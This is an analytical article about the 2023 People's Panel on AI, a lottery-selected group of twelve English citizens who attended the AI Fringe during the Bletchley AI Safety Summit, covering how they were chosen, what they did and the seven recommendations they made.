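# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 Bletchley Summit and AI Fringe

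## The Bletchley summit, the AI Fringe and the open letter

The People's Panel on AI was a group of members of the public who spent the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit, at the start of November 2023, listening to experts on artificial intelligence (AI), questioning them and drafting recommendations. As Davies explained in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such exercises, picked 12 people at random from across England. They attended the AI Fringe, a separate programme of public events that week, but had no seats at the summit itself. The campaign group Connected by Data organised the panel, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches data and AI) and two programmes at the University of Cambridge.

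Sortition means choosing participants by lottery rather than by election or appointment. A mini-public is a small, diverse group of citizens who learn about a question, discuss it with facilitators and report their judgement. Organisers of mini-publics favour a lottery because an open invitation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject, and because hand-picking members invites the suspicion that someone chose them to get a particular answer. Connected by Data had particular reason to worry about that suspicion because, in the same week, it was helping to lead a public campaign against the way the government had set up the summit.

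### A summit about frontier AI

The UK government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in Milton Keynes, on 1 and 2 November. Its introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The government planned to focus on two risks: misuse, for instance by someone seeking help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that depart from human intentions. The summit's five objectives included a shared understanding of these risks, joint research, steps that individual companies should take, and a showcase of good uses of AI.

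Officials planned for about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, said this was because the venue was small and the meeting was meant to be tightly focused, UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

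The official guest list, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series, has 27 governments besides the British one, seven multilateral bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 organisations under the heading of academia and civil society. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent. Neither Connected by Data nor any trade union is on the list.

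On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with uses of AI that were already common in housing, employment, health and justice. The governments affirmed that it was urgent to deal with fairness, bias, privacy and accountability in those areas. They then warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to match, which could differ from country to country.

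The declaration created no legal duties. In it, the governments assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier models and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The governments listed nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia as those who would need to work together on AI safety, but did not include members of the public.

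### The AI Fringe and Connected by Data

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November, in London and elsewhere in the UK. In a paper published afterwards, the AI Fringe partners said it was meant to complement the summit by widening the conversation beyond frontier safety. They wanted to bring together views from industry, civil society and academia, and to give all communities a platform, including those historically left out of such debates. They also wanted to help organisations understand AI well enough to benefit from it.

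The Fringe involved a mix of organisations, including the five that edited the paper: the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, the research programme Responsible AI UK, the AI company Faculty and the advisory firm Milltown Partners. Three of them (Ada Lovelace, Responsible AI UK and Faculty) also had places at Bletchley. Large technology companies took part in the Fringe too, and it was not a protest against the summit. On the panel's first day, its members heard Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, speak at the British Library.

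Connected by Data was closer to protest. It describes itself as a campaign to give communities a powerful say in the decisions about data and AI that affect them. Its founder, Jeni Tennison, had earlier run the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes the open and trustworthy use of data. On 31 October the group held a workshop at the AI and Society Forum, a gathering alongside the Fringe. Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* describes how participants had 45 minutes to design a different agenda for Bletchley. They started from 12 governance challenges drawn up by a House of Commons committee, plus a few from the organisers, and complained that these were about things and not people. They then voted for five themes for their own summit, none of them from the committee's list: people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and regulatory capture, in which an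 industry gains control over its own regulators.

The workshop is good evidence of the concerns of the summit's critics, but not of the public's, because participants had chosen to attend. Selecting participants by lottery is meant to give a more representative picture of public concerns.

### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, Connected by Data released an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. It had co-ordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* listed Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the unions Unite and Unison, and the Cambridge professor of machine learning Neil Lawrence among them. Union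 federations from abroad also signed, including the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. The signatures show that a broad set of institutions supported the letter, but not how many of those workers had an opinion about the summit.

The letter, which the TUC published in full, is short, and its complaints about people, risks and power are easy to run together.

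The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They quoted the government's own guide, in which officials had written that the technology would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another", and argued that the people whose lives it would alter therefore belonged in the discussion.

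On risks, they objected that the agenda leaned too heavily on speculation about remote, existential dangers while AI was already doing harm. They gave examples:

- employers who fire people by algorithm
- lenders who profile applicants unfairly by identity or postcode
- authoritarian biometric surveillance
- predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime, and which the signatories called discredited
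- small businesses and artists losing out as a few large technology companies gain power

They did not dismiss future risks. They said dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, but gave no reasons for this.

Critics concerned about power objected that the corporations building frontier systems were also seeking to shape the rules. Some distrusted the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had called it an undefinable, moving target that leaves existing models outside regulation. Others argued that unequal resources would prevent an equal hearing even if every group had a seat. Progress, in *Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, put the combined market value of just five of the companies present at $6.55 trillion and the annual income of the Alan Turing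 Institute, one of the better-funded non-commercial guests, at £51 million.

The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and for the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and in the work to follow. They did not specify a number of seats or propose a new body. They also did not suggest how to decide who speaks for a community, a question that one co-ordinator in effect answered with the panel.

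### How far the charge of exclusion holds

Some of the campaigners went further than the letter. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the group's Abby Burke accused the government of having "excluded" people who were experiencing harms, along with other critical voices. The guest list makes that hard to sustain as a general claim. Organisations from academia and civil society outnumbered those from industry by 46 to 40. The guests included at least two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of large technology companies. They also included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

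The figure of 46 overstates civil society's presence, however. Seventeen of the entries are universities or university departments. Two others are the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funder of research, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company also listed among the industry guests. Campaigning groups make up a small part of the total. The complaint of exclusion is fully justified for organised labour, since no union was on the list. Davenport, in *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government's 'narrow and restricted' AI strategy*, contrasted this with the United States, where unions had a seat at an AI summit held by the Biden administration. For civil society more widely, the letter's milder phrase, "selective and limited", is more accurate than "excluded".

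Civil society guests inside Bletchley said much the same. On 1 November seven organisations and five individual experts among the attendees signed a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing law first, and then to add compulsory independent testing, routes to redress, rules on legal liability and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They also argued, as the open letter had not, that a society without the institutions and laws to handle today's harms will be unprepared for future ones. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the appeal did not come only from people who doubt such risks. They acknowledged that only "a small subset" of the civil society organisations working on AI had been invited, and that they could not speak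 for the diverse communities that AI affects.

Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, presented the critics' view of company power to government leaders and company executives on the second day. In Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". Her main argument was that a handful of firms hold the data, computing power, talent and capital, and that the push towards ever larger models makes everyone else more dependent on them. She welcomed the idea of independent testing before release, which Sunak had just announced, but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. The chair's summary records that several other participants also suggested voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course.

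### The government's case

Computer Weekly, Left Foot Forward and PoliticsHome (in *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*) covered the letter. None printed a direct government reply, though ministers and officials had already made their case.

The guide to the summit defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms to individuals and nations, including psychological and economic harms. The summit itself had a narrower focus on frontier risks. The guide said that bias, misinformation and mass automation also mattered, but that other processes were already dealing with them, including work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and the UK government's white paper on AI regulation. Frontier risks, by contrast, were new, the technology was moving fast, and no equivalent international conversation existed. PoliticsHome described these risks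 as a gap in knowledge that the UK could fill while the EU and the United States were already shaping regulation. Sunak also cited the severity of the risks in a speech on 26 October, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did materialise.

This is a reasonable division of labour between forums, and it answers a good part of the complaint about risks. It is a weaker answer on domestic policy, because Sunak said in the same speech that the UK would not rush to regulate. People with a grievance about an algorithm at work could fairly ask which process would help them, and when. The division also does little to justify the guest list. If frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon, everybody has a stake in their safety, and officials conceded in the guide that frontier safety "impacts us all".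 The need for a small meeting explains why most organisations were left out, but not why there was no place for a single union.

The summit was broader than the writers of the open letter had feared. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the government had widened its plans over the summer, after feedback, to include issues such as misinformation. One roundtable on the first day dealt entirely with risks to society, including elections, crime and inequality. According to the chair's summary, participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Connected by Data's own *Data Policy Digest* (2023) acknowledged that the declaration began with existing uses and harms. None of this produced agreement on priorities. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a reflection from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, described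 a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley about what the challenges were.

### What the government asked the public

In June 2023, months before the summit, a member asked in Parliament what the government was doing to include civil society, academia and people who had experienced algorithmic harm. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the summit would bring together key countries, leading technology companies and researchers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Five days later in the House of Lords, an archbishop pressed him on civil society, and he promised "a broad church" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

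The UK government then held official events before the summit with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. Its count of all pre-summit events reached 24. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page on pre-summit engagement called the exercise a "truly inclusive public dialogue" and reported that hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations had taken part. The participants it described came mainly from business, academia, charities, the media and think tanks. Everyone else could join online question-and-answer sessions, one with Clifford on X and one with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on LinkedIn. *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, written by a member of the House of Lords for City AM, described these sessions as the only parts of the programme open to the public and called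 for experiments with citizens' assemblies.

The panel's organisers objected to one passage of the official summary, which reported that some contributors had said "public scepticism and fears" were hindering the adoption of AI and that more communication about its benefits would help. Davies said the engagement had involved few, if any, direct discussions with members of the public about the reasons for their distrust, and in his view the contributors had settled on a publicity campaign without first asking them. The panel's first afternoon had given him reason to doubt that such a campaign would work, because learning more about particular technologies seemed likely to make people trust some of them more and others less.

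His criticism of the format is sound. An online session in which a minister answers selected questions is not a discussion, and the government listed no event at which ordinary citizens deliberated. He was less fair to the summary as a whole, which also recorded calls to hear public views when designing regulation and a suggestion that citizen engagement was central to gathering representative information.

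The same idea reached Bletchley through Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who chaired the roundtable on risks to society. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that she highlighted calls at the summit to bring randomly selected citizens into AI advisory bodies and institutions. The official account of her roundtable, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says governments should seek to include a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, for example on advisory boards, but it doesn't mention random selection. Connected by Data had an obvious interest in the stronger version. The difference matters in practice because a government that appoints citizens to a board still chooses which ones it will hear, a choice it gives up under random selection.

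## How the panel was chosen and what it did

Connected by Data (2024) described the panel as a deliberative review, meaning a mini-public that follows an event or proposal and publishes an assessment of it. The closest established model is Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot proposal and reports on it to other voters.

### The Oregon model

Citizens in Oregon can put a new law or a constitutional amendment directly to a public vote. The proposals can be long and technical, several may appear on one ballot, and the campaigns for and against them often run misleading advertisements. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, describes the state's 2012 attempt to give voters better information. The organisers picked two groups of 24 voters by stratified selection, a lottery constrained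 to match the make-up of the electorate. Each group spent five days on a single measure, one about corporate tax refunds and the other about private casinos.

Both groups started on Monday with an introduction to the process and the measure. On Tuesday they heard the two campaigns present their cases and rebut each other, and on Wednesday they questioned witnesses they had picked from a list. They heard the campaigns again on Thursday. By Friday they had written a one-page statement with key findings and arguments on each side, which Oregon's Secretary of State printed in the official pamphlet for voters. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes (2019), supporters and opponents get equal time unless most of the panel decides otherwise.

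The members do not have to reach a consensus. In the casino group, 17 of the 24 opposed the measure, and the statement included both their reasons and those of the minority in favour. Knobloch and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the voters who read the 2012 statements found them helpful in deciding how to vote.

### Reviewing a conference

A conference is harder to review in this way than a ballot measure. Oregon voters answer one yes-or-no question, and the two campaigns have every reason to correct each other's claims. The AI Fringe was a week of talks on subjects from the creative industries to elections, with no motion to accept or reject. An Oregon panel also writes for people who are about to vote, whereas the People's Panel wrote for governments, companies and charities that were free to ignore it. Connected by Data acknowledged this, suggesting that such a review could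 give members of the public some influence over decision makers, though it might not make them decision makers themselves.

In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies listed four tasks for the members: to summarise what they had learned, to assess it against their hopes and expectations, to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and to make recommendations. Only the first two tasks reviewed the week's events. The other two invited the members to propose policy, which was a much wider subject than a single ballot measure, and the members had a day less to cover it.

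As in Oregon, the members did not all have to agree, and the AI Fringe partners acknowledged that the members had not agreed on every point. But the organisers did not show disagreement the way Oregon did. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) presents the seven recommendations as a single list with no vote counts or minority statement, so readers cannot tell from it which recommendations had everyone's support and which were compromises.

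### Who ran it and who paid

Connected by Data organised the panel and hired Hopkins Van Mil, a social research company, to run the discussions. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) describes the company's job as helping members to engage with the Fringe "meaningfully and with confidence". The company's director, Henrietta Hopkins, was the lead facilitator.

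The Mozilla Foundation was the project's anchor funder. Two Cambridge bodies, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, also funded it. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. An advisory group included people from the institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe. The project took six weeks from design to delivery, which Hopkins said was much faster than other processes her company had run.

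### The lottery

Davies explained in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that recruitment began with an opt-in list of potential participants. The Sortition Foundation sent them information about the panel, and more than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation then drew 12 of these people at random, within constraints that kept the group mixed.

The 12 were evenly split by gender and aged between 22 and 70. Their ethnic mix broadly matched that of the UK population, and they came from both rural and urban areas. Tennison and Davies add that the selection took account of region and of how deprived each person's area was. The members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

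The foundation also stratified by familiarity with AI. Some members felt confident explaining how it works, while others were completely new to the subject. This was a sensible precaution because people who already follow AI are more likely to volunteer for a panel about it. A plain lottery among the 490 could easily have produced a group of enthusiasts.

All the members came from England. KCESP described them as coming from across the UK, but the bulletins consistently say England, and Davies published a map of where they had travelled from. The panel therefore had no one from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland when it made recommendations about how the UK should govern AI.

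Davies wrote that 12 members met at the introductory session, but he thanked only 11 by name at the end of the week, and the AI Fringe paper lists the same 11. None of the bulletins explains the difference. Losing one member would not be unusual. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens’ Jury?* reports that the Sortition Foundation recruited 34 people for a citizens' jury in England, of whom 30 committed to the process and 28 voted on the final day.

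### What 12 people can represent

Twelve people are too few to mirror a population as a survey sample can. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a simple random draw of 12 people has about a 28% chance of including no one from that group (0.9 to the power 12). For 60 people, the size of a Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2024, the chance is about 0.2%.

The same calculation for groups of other sizes gives the following chances of missing a group entirely:

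| Group's share of the population | 12 people (People's Panel) | 24 people (Oregon) | 60 people (Belgium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 55% |

Stratification removes this risk only for the traits that the organisers choose to balance. The Sortition Foundation could make sure that the panel included women, people from the countryside and people who knew nothing about AI, but it could not do the same for disability, religion or political opinion, which were not among its criteria. In Oregon, by contrast, the law puts party affiliation and voting history near the top of the list of criteria.

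A small panel also cannot include every combination of traits. Two genders, three age bands and the nine regions of England alone make 54 combinations, more than 12 places can cover. A panel could have the right number of women and of over-65s but no women over 65. A group that is represented usually has only one or two members on the panel, too few to show how much opinion varies within the group.

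The balance of views on such a panel is therefore weak evidence of public opinion. If the public were evenly split on a question, at least eight members of a random group of 12 would take the same side about 39% of the time. A random group of 60 would produce a majority of two-thirds or more only about 1% of the time.

The organisers wanted considered opinions and did not present the panel as a poll. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI*, said deliberation could "dig deeper" than surveys of public attitudes. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who sat on the advisory group, later said both had a place, large surveys for capturing the attitudes of many people and deliberation for questions with difficult trade-offs. A panel of 12 can raise concerns that experts have overlooked and show which proposals a varied group is willing to put forward after some thought, but a survey is needed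 to measure how many other people share those views.

### The opt-in list and Belgium's postal lottery

The opt-in list caused a separate problem, which drawing a larger panel from it would not have solved. Everyone on the list had already taken a step towards joining exercises like this one, and the 490 had then volunteered a second time. Balancing the panel by age or region does not make its members typical of people who would never sign up. Davies did not say how many people were on the list, so there is no response rate to compare with other panels.

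Belgium's foreign ministry started at an earlier stage, with people who had not signed up for anything. It held its panel during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the official report by the participation consultancy Missions Publiques, the organisers picked 16,200 addresses at random from a database covering three million residents and posted a personal invitation to each. They received 1,170 replies, a response rate of 7.22%, and drew 60 people from these. The ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, put the number of replies at 1,070, but the published response rate fits the higher figure.

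The Belgian organisers also tried to attract people who rarely take part. They sent half of the letters to people in less favourable socioeconomic situations, who tend to be less willing to join. Participants got 320 euros each for completing the panel, childcare if they had young children and a hotel room if they lived far from Brussels. All 60 turned up at the start, and three later dropped out.

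Even so, the panel was more educated than the organisers had intended. They wanted 22% of the places to go to people with no more than a lower secondary education, but such people filled only 10 of the 60. People with a non-university higher education took 32% of the places, against a target of 22%. More than nine in ten of those invited never signed up, so a postal lottery also involves self-selection. Unlike an opt-in list, though, it at least invites people who would never join one.

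Lack of time probably explains why Connected by Data used the list. The Belgian panel first met to deliberate on 24 February, more than six weeks after its letters went out on 9 January. The People's Panel took less time than that from design to delivery. The Sortition Foundation recruits by post for other panels. It wrote to 7,000 addresses for the Nuffield Council's jury, and the UK government engaged it to write to thousands of households for a 2026 panel on digital ID with up to 120 members.

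### From the first call to the last morning

The members met on Zoom on Wednesday 25 October for a two-hour introduction. Some had used AI at work or used ChatGPT to plan holidays, and others had never used an AI tool. Asked to sum up how they felt about AI in one word, they gave answers including "curious", "intrigued", "frightened" and "trepidation". Tennison and Davies later wrote that fear was the predominant emotion at the start. Only about half of the ten words that Davies published express worry or doubt, but he did not report how many people gave each one.

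On Tuesday 31 October they travelled to London. The organisers began with AI already in daily use, such as social media, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. This gave people who knew nothing about frontier models something to judge from experience. Members asked, for instance, whether smart speakers should have different default settings for the recordings they make. Davies thought discussing rules for familiar products could also help regulate frontier ones.

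They then went to the British Library for their first Fringe session. They heard Nick Clegg of Meta, Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times, and a discussion of AI safety with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. The day ended with an hour of reflection, which included input from Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation.

Wednesday 1 November, the first day of the summit, was mostly practical. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, described a morning session with ChatGPT in which a user asked who the prime minister was. ChatGPT named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before, and gave January 2022 as the date of its last update. Many members were surprised to learn that the model relied on data collected up to a certain date and had no live information.

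The same day, the panel visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a project in which members of the public talk to scientists in small groups or one to one. KCESP ran a session specially for them, with conversations on AI in health, work and creativity, and on AI and truth. A timer gave each conversation 15 minutes, though visitors to the lab that day sometimes turned it over to keep talking. Several panel members called these conversations a highlight of the week.

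At a Fringe session on public voice, panel members in the audience asked whether the discussion should start from what is good for society instead of the technology. That evening, they discussed this in small groups, asking questions such as how people want to work and travel and whether they need schools. A carer or a tearoom owner can answer such questions as well as an engineer can, and the answers may not involve AI.

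On Thursday 2 November the members turned to what governments and others should do. After Fringe sessions on the future of work, they moved to the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre, and watched recordings of the summit's livestream. These showed the first day's closing plenary, where the working groups reported their conclusions. The members did not go to Bletchley. They could assess the Bletchley Declaration and the public summaries, but they did not see the private discussions.

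Back at the British Library, the panel had a session of its own with four experts, whom Connected by Data named as:

- Katie Arthur, from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
- Martin Tisné, of Luminate Strategic Initiatives
- Jack Stilgoe, of Responsible AI UK
- Abigail Gilbert, of the Institute for the Future of Work

They discussed the roles of different stakeholders in governing AI. None of the four came from an AI company, so the members heard the industry's case mainly at Fringe events, where they had less chance to question the speakers. The members later attended a Fringe discussion on protecting democratic institutions. Its speakers included people from Adobe and UNESCO, and Marietje Schaake, who had been at the summit the day before.

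The last exercise on Thursday was a "postcard from the future", in which members imagined life in 2028 if AI had gone well. Janet, a panel member, recalled that by then they had been waking at 3am to write down questions for the next day.

The panel had Friday morning, 3 November, to judge how well the Fringe and the summit had represented public concerns and to draft its recommendations. At 13:30 it presented the results at Friends House in Euston, to an audience in the room and on Zoom. Those who responded included people from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google. Davies then asked everyone present whether they could commit to championing any of the recommendations.

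## What the panel recommended and how it judged the summit

The members presented seven recommendations at Friends House. In shortened form, and in the numbering that Davies published that day, they were:

1. a global governing body for AI
2. a UK system for governing AI with citizens at its centre
3. awareness raising about AI throughout society
4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training
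5. a continuing national conversation, which would include keeping the People's Panel
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of how AI should serve human needs
7. transparency from everyone involved, at all times

Most of the recommendations came with only a sentence of explanation, which is unsurprising after a single morning of drafting. Recommendations 1, 2, 5 and 6 are mainly about who should take part in decisions on AI rather than what they should decide. Tennison and Davies attribute this emphasis to the members' experience of the panel. The organisers' brief, which asked for ideas on public involvement, probably contributed too.

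### A global body that includes citizens

The global body would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and make sure the global south (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) had a part in regulation. The proposal went well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which left policy to each country. The members did not include companies in their list, and the word "impartial" suggests they wanted experts with no financial stake in the outcome.

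The panel did not say what powers the body should have. The body could publish voluntary standards, inspect developers, or license the training of the largest models. Inspection and licensing would need a treaty, and the United States and China would have to accept outside control over their companies.

The members also left open how to choose the citizens, which governments would have to settle before any citizen could take part. If the citizens were drawn by lottery from the world's population, more than a third would come from India and China, and fewer than one in 100 from the UK. If every country had the same number of seats, Malta would have as many as India.

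### Who would decide in the UK

For the UK, the members proposed roundtables of scientists, researchers, ethicists, civil society, academia and industry that would supply evidence and then work with the government and citizens on decisions. One member said of the government and the experts, "They need to come to the middle, and the middle is us: citizens." The same member wanted citizens to be able to object when a technology had gone too far and to support a medical advance straight away.

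Connected by Data later described this system in two ways. In Tennison and Davies's version, experts provide evidence and citizens then make decisions jointly with the government. In the AI Fringe paper, citizens join experts and industry as one more group that ministers hear from while policy takes shape, with "meaningful opportunities for influence". The members' own sentence is consistent with both versions.

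The difference would matter if ministers and citizens disagreed, for example if ministers wanted facial recognition on high streets and the citizens voted against it. If the citizens' vote were final, Parliament would have to give them that power by law and explain why an unelected group could overrule ministers. If ministers made the final decision, the system would be close to ordinary consultation, though requiring them to publish their reasons for rejecting the citizens' view would strengthen it.

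The members also did not say which decisions the system would cover. These could range from national legislation to one hospital's choice of software. Civil society contributors to the AI Fringe paper suggested some places to start, including policymaking at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the work of the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models.

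In recommendation 5, the members defended the role of citizens by comparing it with jury service, where the state already trusts ordinary people with life-changing decisions. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that AI is too technical for the public, because jurors also weigh expert evidence they could not have produced themselves. But it is a poor argument for keeping the same panel, since jurors usually hear only one case. Members of a standing panel would learn more each year, but they would also become less like the public and closer to the people running the process. Replacing some of them by lottery at intervals would help, but the members proposed no term of office, rotation or budget.

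### Education and the retraining pot

Recommendation 3 called for raising awareness in classrooms, homes, workplaces and communities of both the opportunities of AI and risks such as addiction to social media. One member said that children need to learn early to tell what is real from what is not. The member added that teachers would need time and resources for this, and asked where the money would come from. The panel had no answer, and it did not say who would write the material, which matters if companies that sell AI to schools offer to do it.

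In Recommendation 4, the members suggested that support for workers could include an employer-funded "tax pot" for training and reskilling. They worried about job losses and about how AI would change the jobs that remained, and one stressed "giving the opportunity equally" to people who had to move into other work.

The biggest gap in this proposal is that it doesn't say which employers would pay. A levy on all of them would be simple, but a tearoom would then help pay for jobs lost in a call centre. A levy only on firms that replace workers with AI would put the cost on those that gain, but they could dispute whether AI had caused a particular redundancy. They could also cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would leave no redundancies to count. The problem is already a practical one, since King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026)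 reports that 22% of UK employers had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI.

The members also did not specify a rate or say whether self-employed people could draw on the pot. Tennison and Davies left the pot out when they listed the recommendations in their later article.

### A flight recorder for AI

As an example of transparency under recommendation 7, the panel suggested a "black box" for AI models, similar to the one on an aircraft that records flight data for investigators to read after an accident. In discussions of AI, the term usually means a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. The panel's black box would protect intellectual property in normal times, but could be "shared openly when things go wrong".

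In the AI Fringe paper, Connected by Data described the recorder more narrowly, as a tamper-proof audit trail that investigators and inquiries could use when it was in the public interest. Under the members' wording, journalists and rival companies could also read the record after a failure. Restricting access to investigators is closer to practice in aviation, where investigators publish their findings but generally do not release the cockpit audio. It would protect trade secrets better, but the public would have to trust the investigators.

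Neither version specifies who would hold the record. If the developer kept it, tamper-proofing could stop the company from altering entries, but not from recording too little. A regulator would be more independent, but it would have to guard a large store of commercial secrets and perhaps users' private conversations. An outside body could instead store the record encrypted and release the key only to investigators.

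Deciding when to open the record would be harder than in aviation. A plane crash is obvious, but a lender's model can reject too many applicants from one postcode without any single rejection looking wrong. Someone might need the record to discover the problem, so a workable rule would have to let a regulator open it on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof of harm. Thousands of businesses may also build products on the same model, so the developer's record might not show what happened in any one of them.

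The recommendation's heading asks for transparency at all times, but the recorder does not go that far. One member wanted "full disclosure" of things such as social media algorithms, while another spoke of balancing revenue with honesty to the public. The recorder's position is closer to the second member's.

### What AI should be for

Recommendation 6 grew out of the members' question at the Fringe about starting from what is good for society. Davies recorded how this question changed their discussion of the creative industries. Members asked whether it was worth using AI to write scripts or make films more efficiently if people lost their jobs or had less room for creativity. Some felt they were being offered "progress for progress sake". The recommendation is the vaguest of the seven. It does not say who would draw up the shared vision, or what should happen to a profitable product that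 did not fit it.

The members were more specific in the postcards they wrote from an imagined 2028. Connected by Data published their hopes:

- good education about AI, so that the future is not frightening, and teaching tailored to each person
- cheaper transport with more choice, including automated cars
- progress in cancer research, help for health staff with daily work, and automated prescriptions
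- better crop rotation, food security and less hunger
- affordable housing, with AI analysing land use and supporting better inheritance policies
- protection from harmful content, backed by laws with serious consequences
- a better balance between work and life, and support for people who lose their jobs
- less time on screens, and more independence for people with limited mobility

The people who expressed these hopes did not want to stop AI. Some of the hopes depend more on politics than on technology. Software can find land for housing, but elected politicians still have to decide whether to build on it and how to tax inheritance.

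The members also discussed red lines for AI. According to Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, these ruled out AI that increases inequality or division, profiling that undermines equality, and abuse of personal data. The members also did not want AI to replace people where human contact is best for society, or to take over critical roles such as judge and juror.

Lawmakers could write a ban on AI judges fairly easily, but a ban on any increase in inequality would be much harder to write because new technologies often reach richer people first. A strict ban on increasing inequality could rule out the personalised teaching the members hoped for, if wealthier families bought it first.

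The panel called for binding law, but this is easy to miss because it appears in the AI Fringe paper's account of the discussions, not among the seven recommendations. Members wanted both global and national rules, with consequences for those who broke them. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. They did not say whether the penalties should be fines, bans on products or something else. They also asked why the UK was not developing stronger law, as the European Union was. This put them at odds with Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate.

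### From fear to qualified hope

The members began the week quite fearful, but by Wednesday some were more hopeful. Their sessions with ChatGPT and with scientists had shown them what AI could not do. One member concluded that because medical AI learns from existing data, it cannot be better than a doctor where the data are missing. Another thought its main benefit was saving time. A facilitator summed up the mood: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Tennison and Davies attribute the change to AI coming to seem less magical and more like a tool the members could use.

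Members' views changed unevenly. One member was "still on the fence", but had different hopes and concerns from before. Another had stopped hoping that AI would go away and decided to learn about it. Members also developed new worries, including how AI would disrupt education and whether uses that were good in the public sector could be dangerous in private hands. A facilitator later said that "a number of" participants had left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge AI that did not work in their interests. The organisers' accounts do not count members' views before and after, so the size of the shift is unknown.

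Learning about AI does not always reassure people. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed research on public attitudes for the Ada Lovelace Institute. It found that people in Britain with degrees, and people who felt better informed about technology, were less likely than others to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising. A June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, reported in *AI* by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, found that attitudes had become more negative over three years. Young adults used AI more regularly than others and were confident in using it, but saw more risks than benefits.

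The panel's hope came from learning about AI with time to question scientists and try the tools. It also rested partly on temporary limits in the tools. Later versions of ChatGPT, for example, can search the web for current information. People who feel safer because a system is weak may need to reconsider when it improves.

### The panel's verdict on the week

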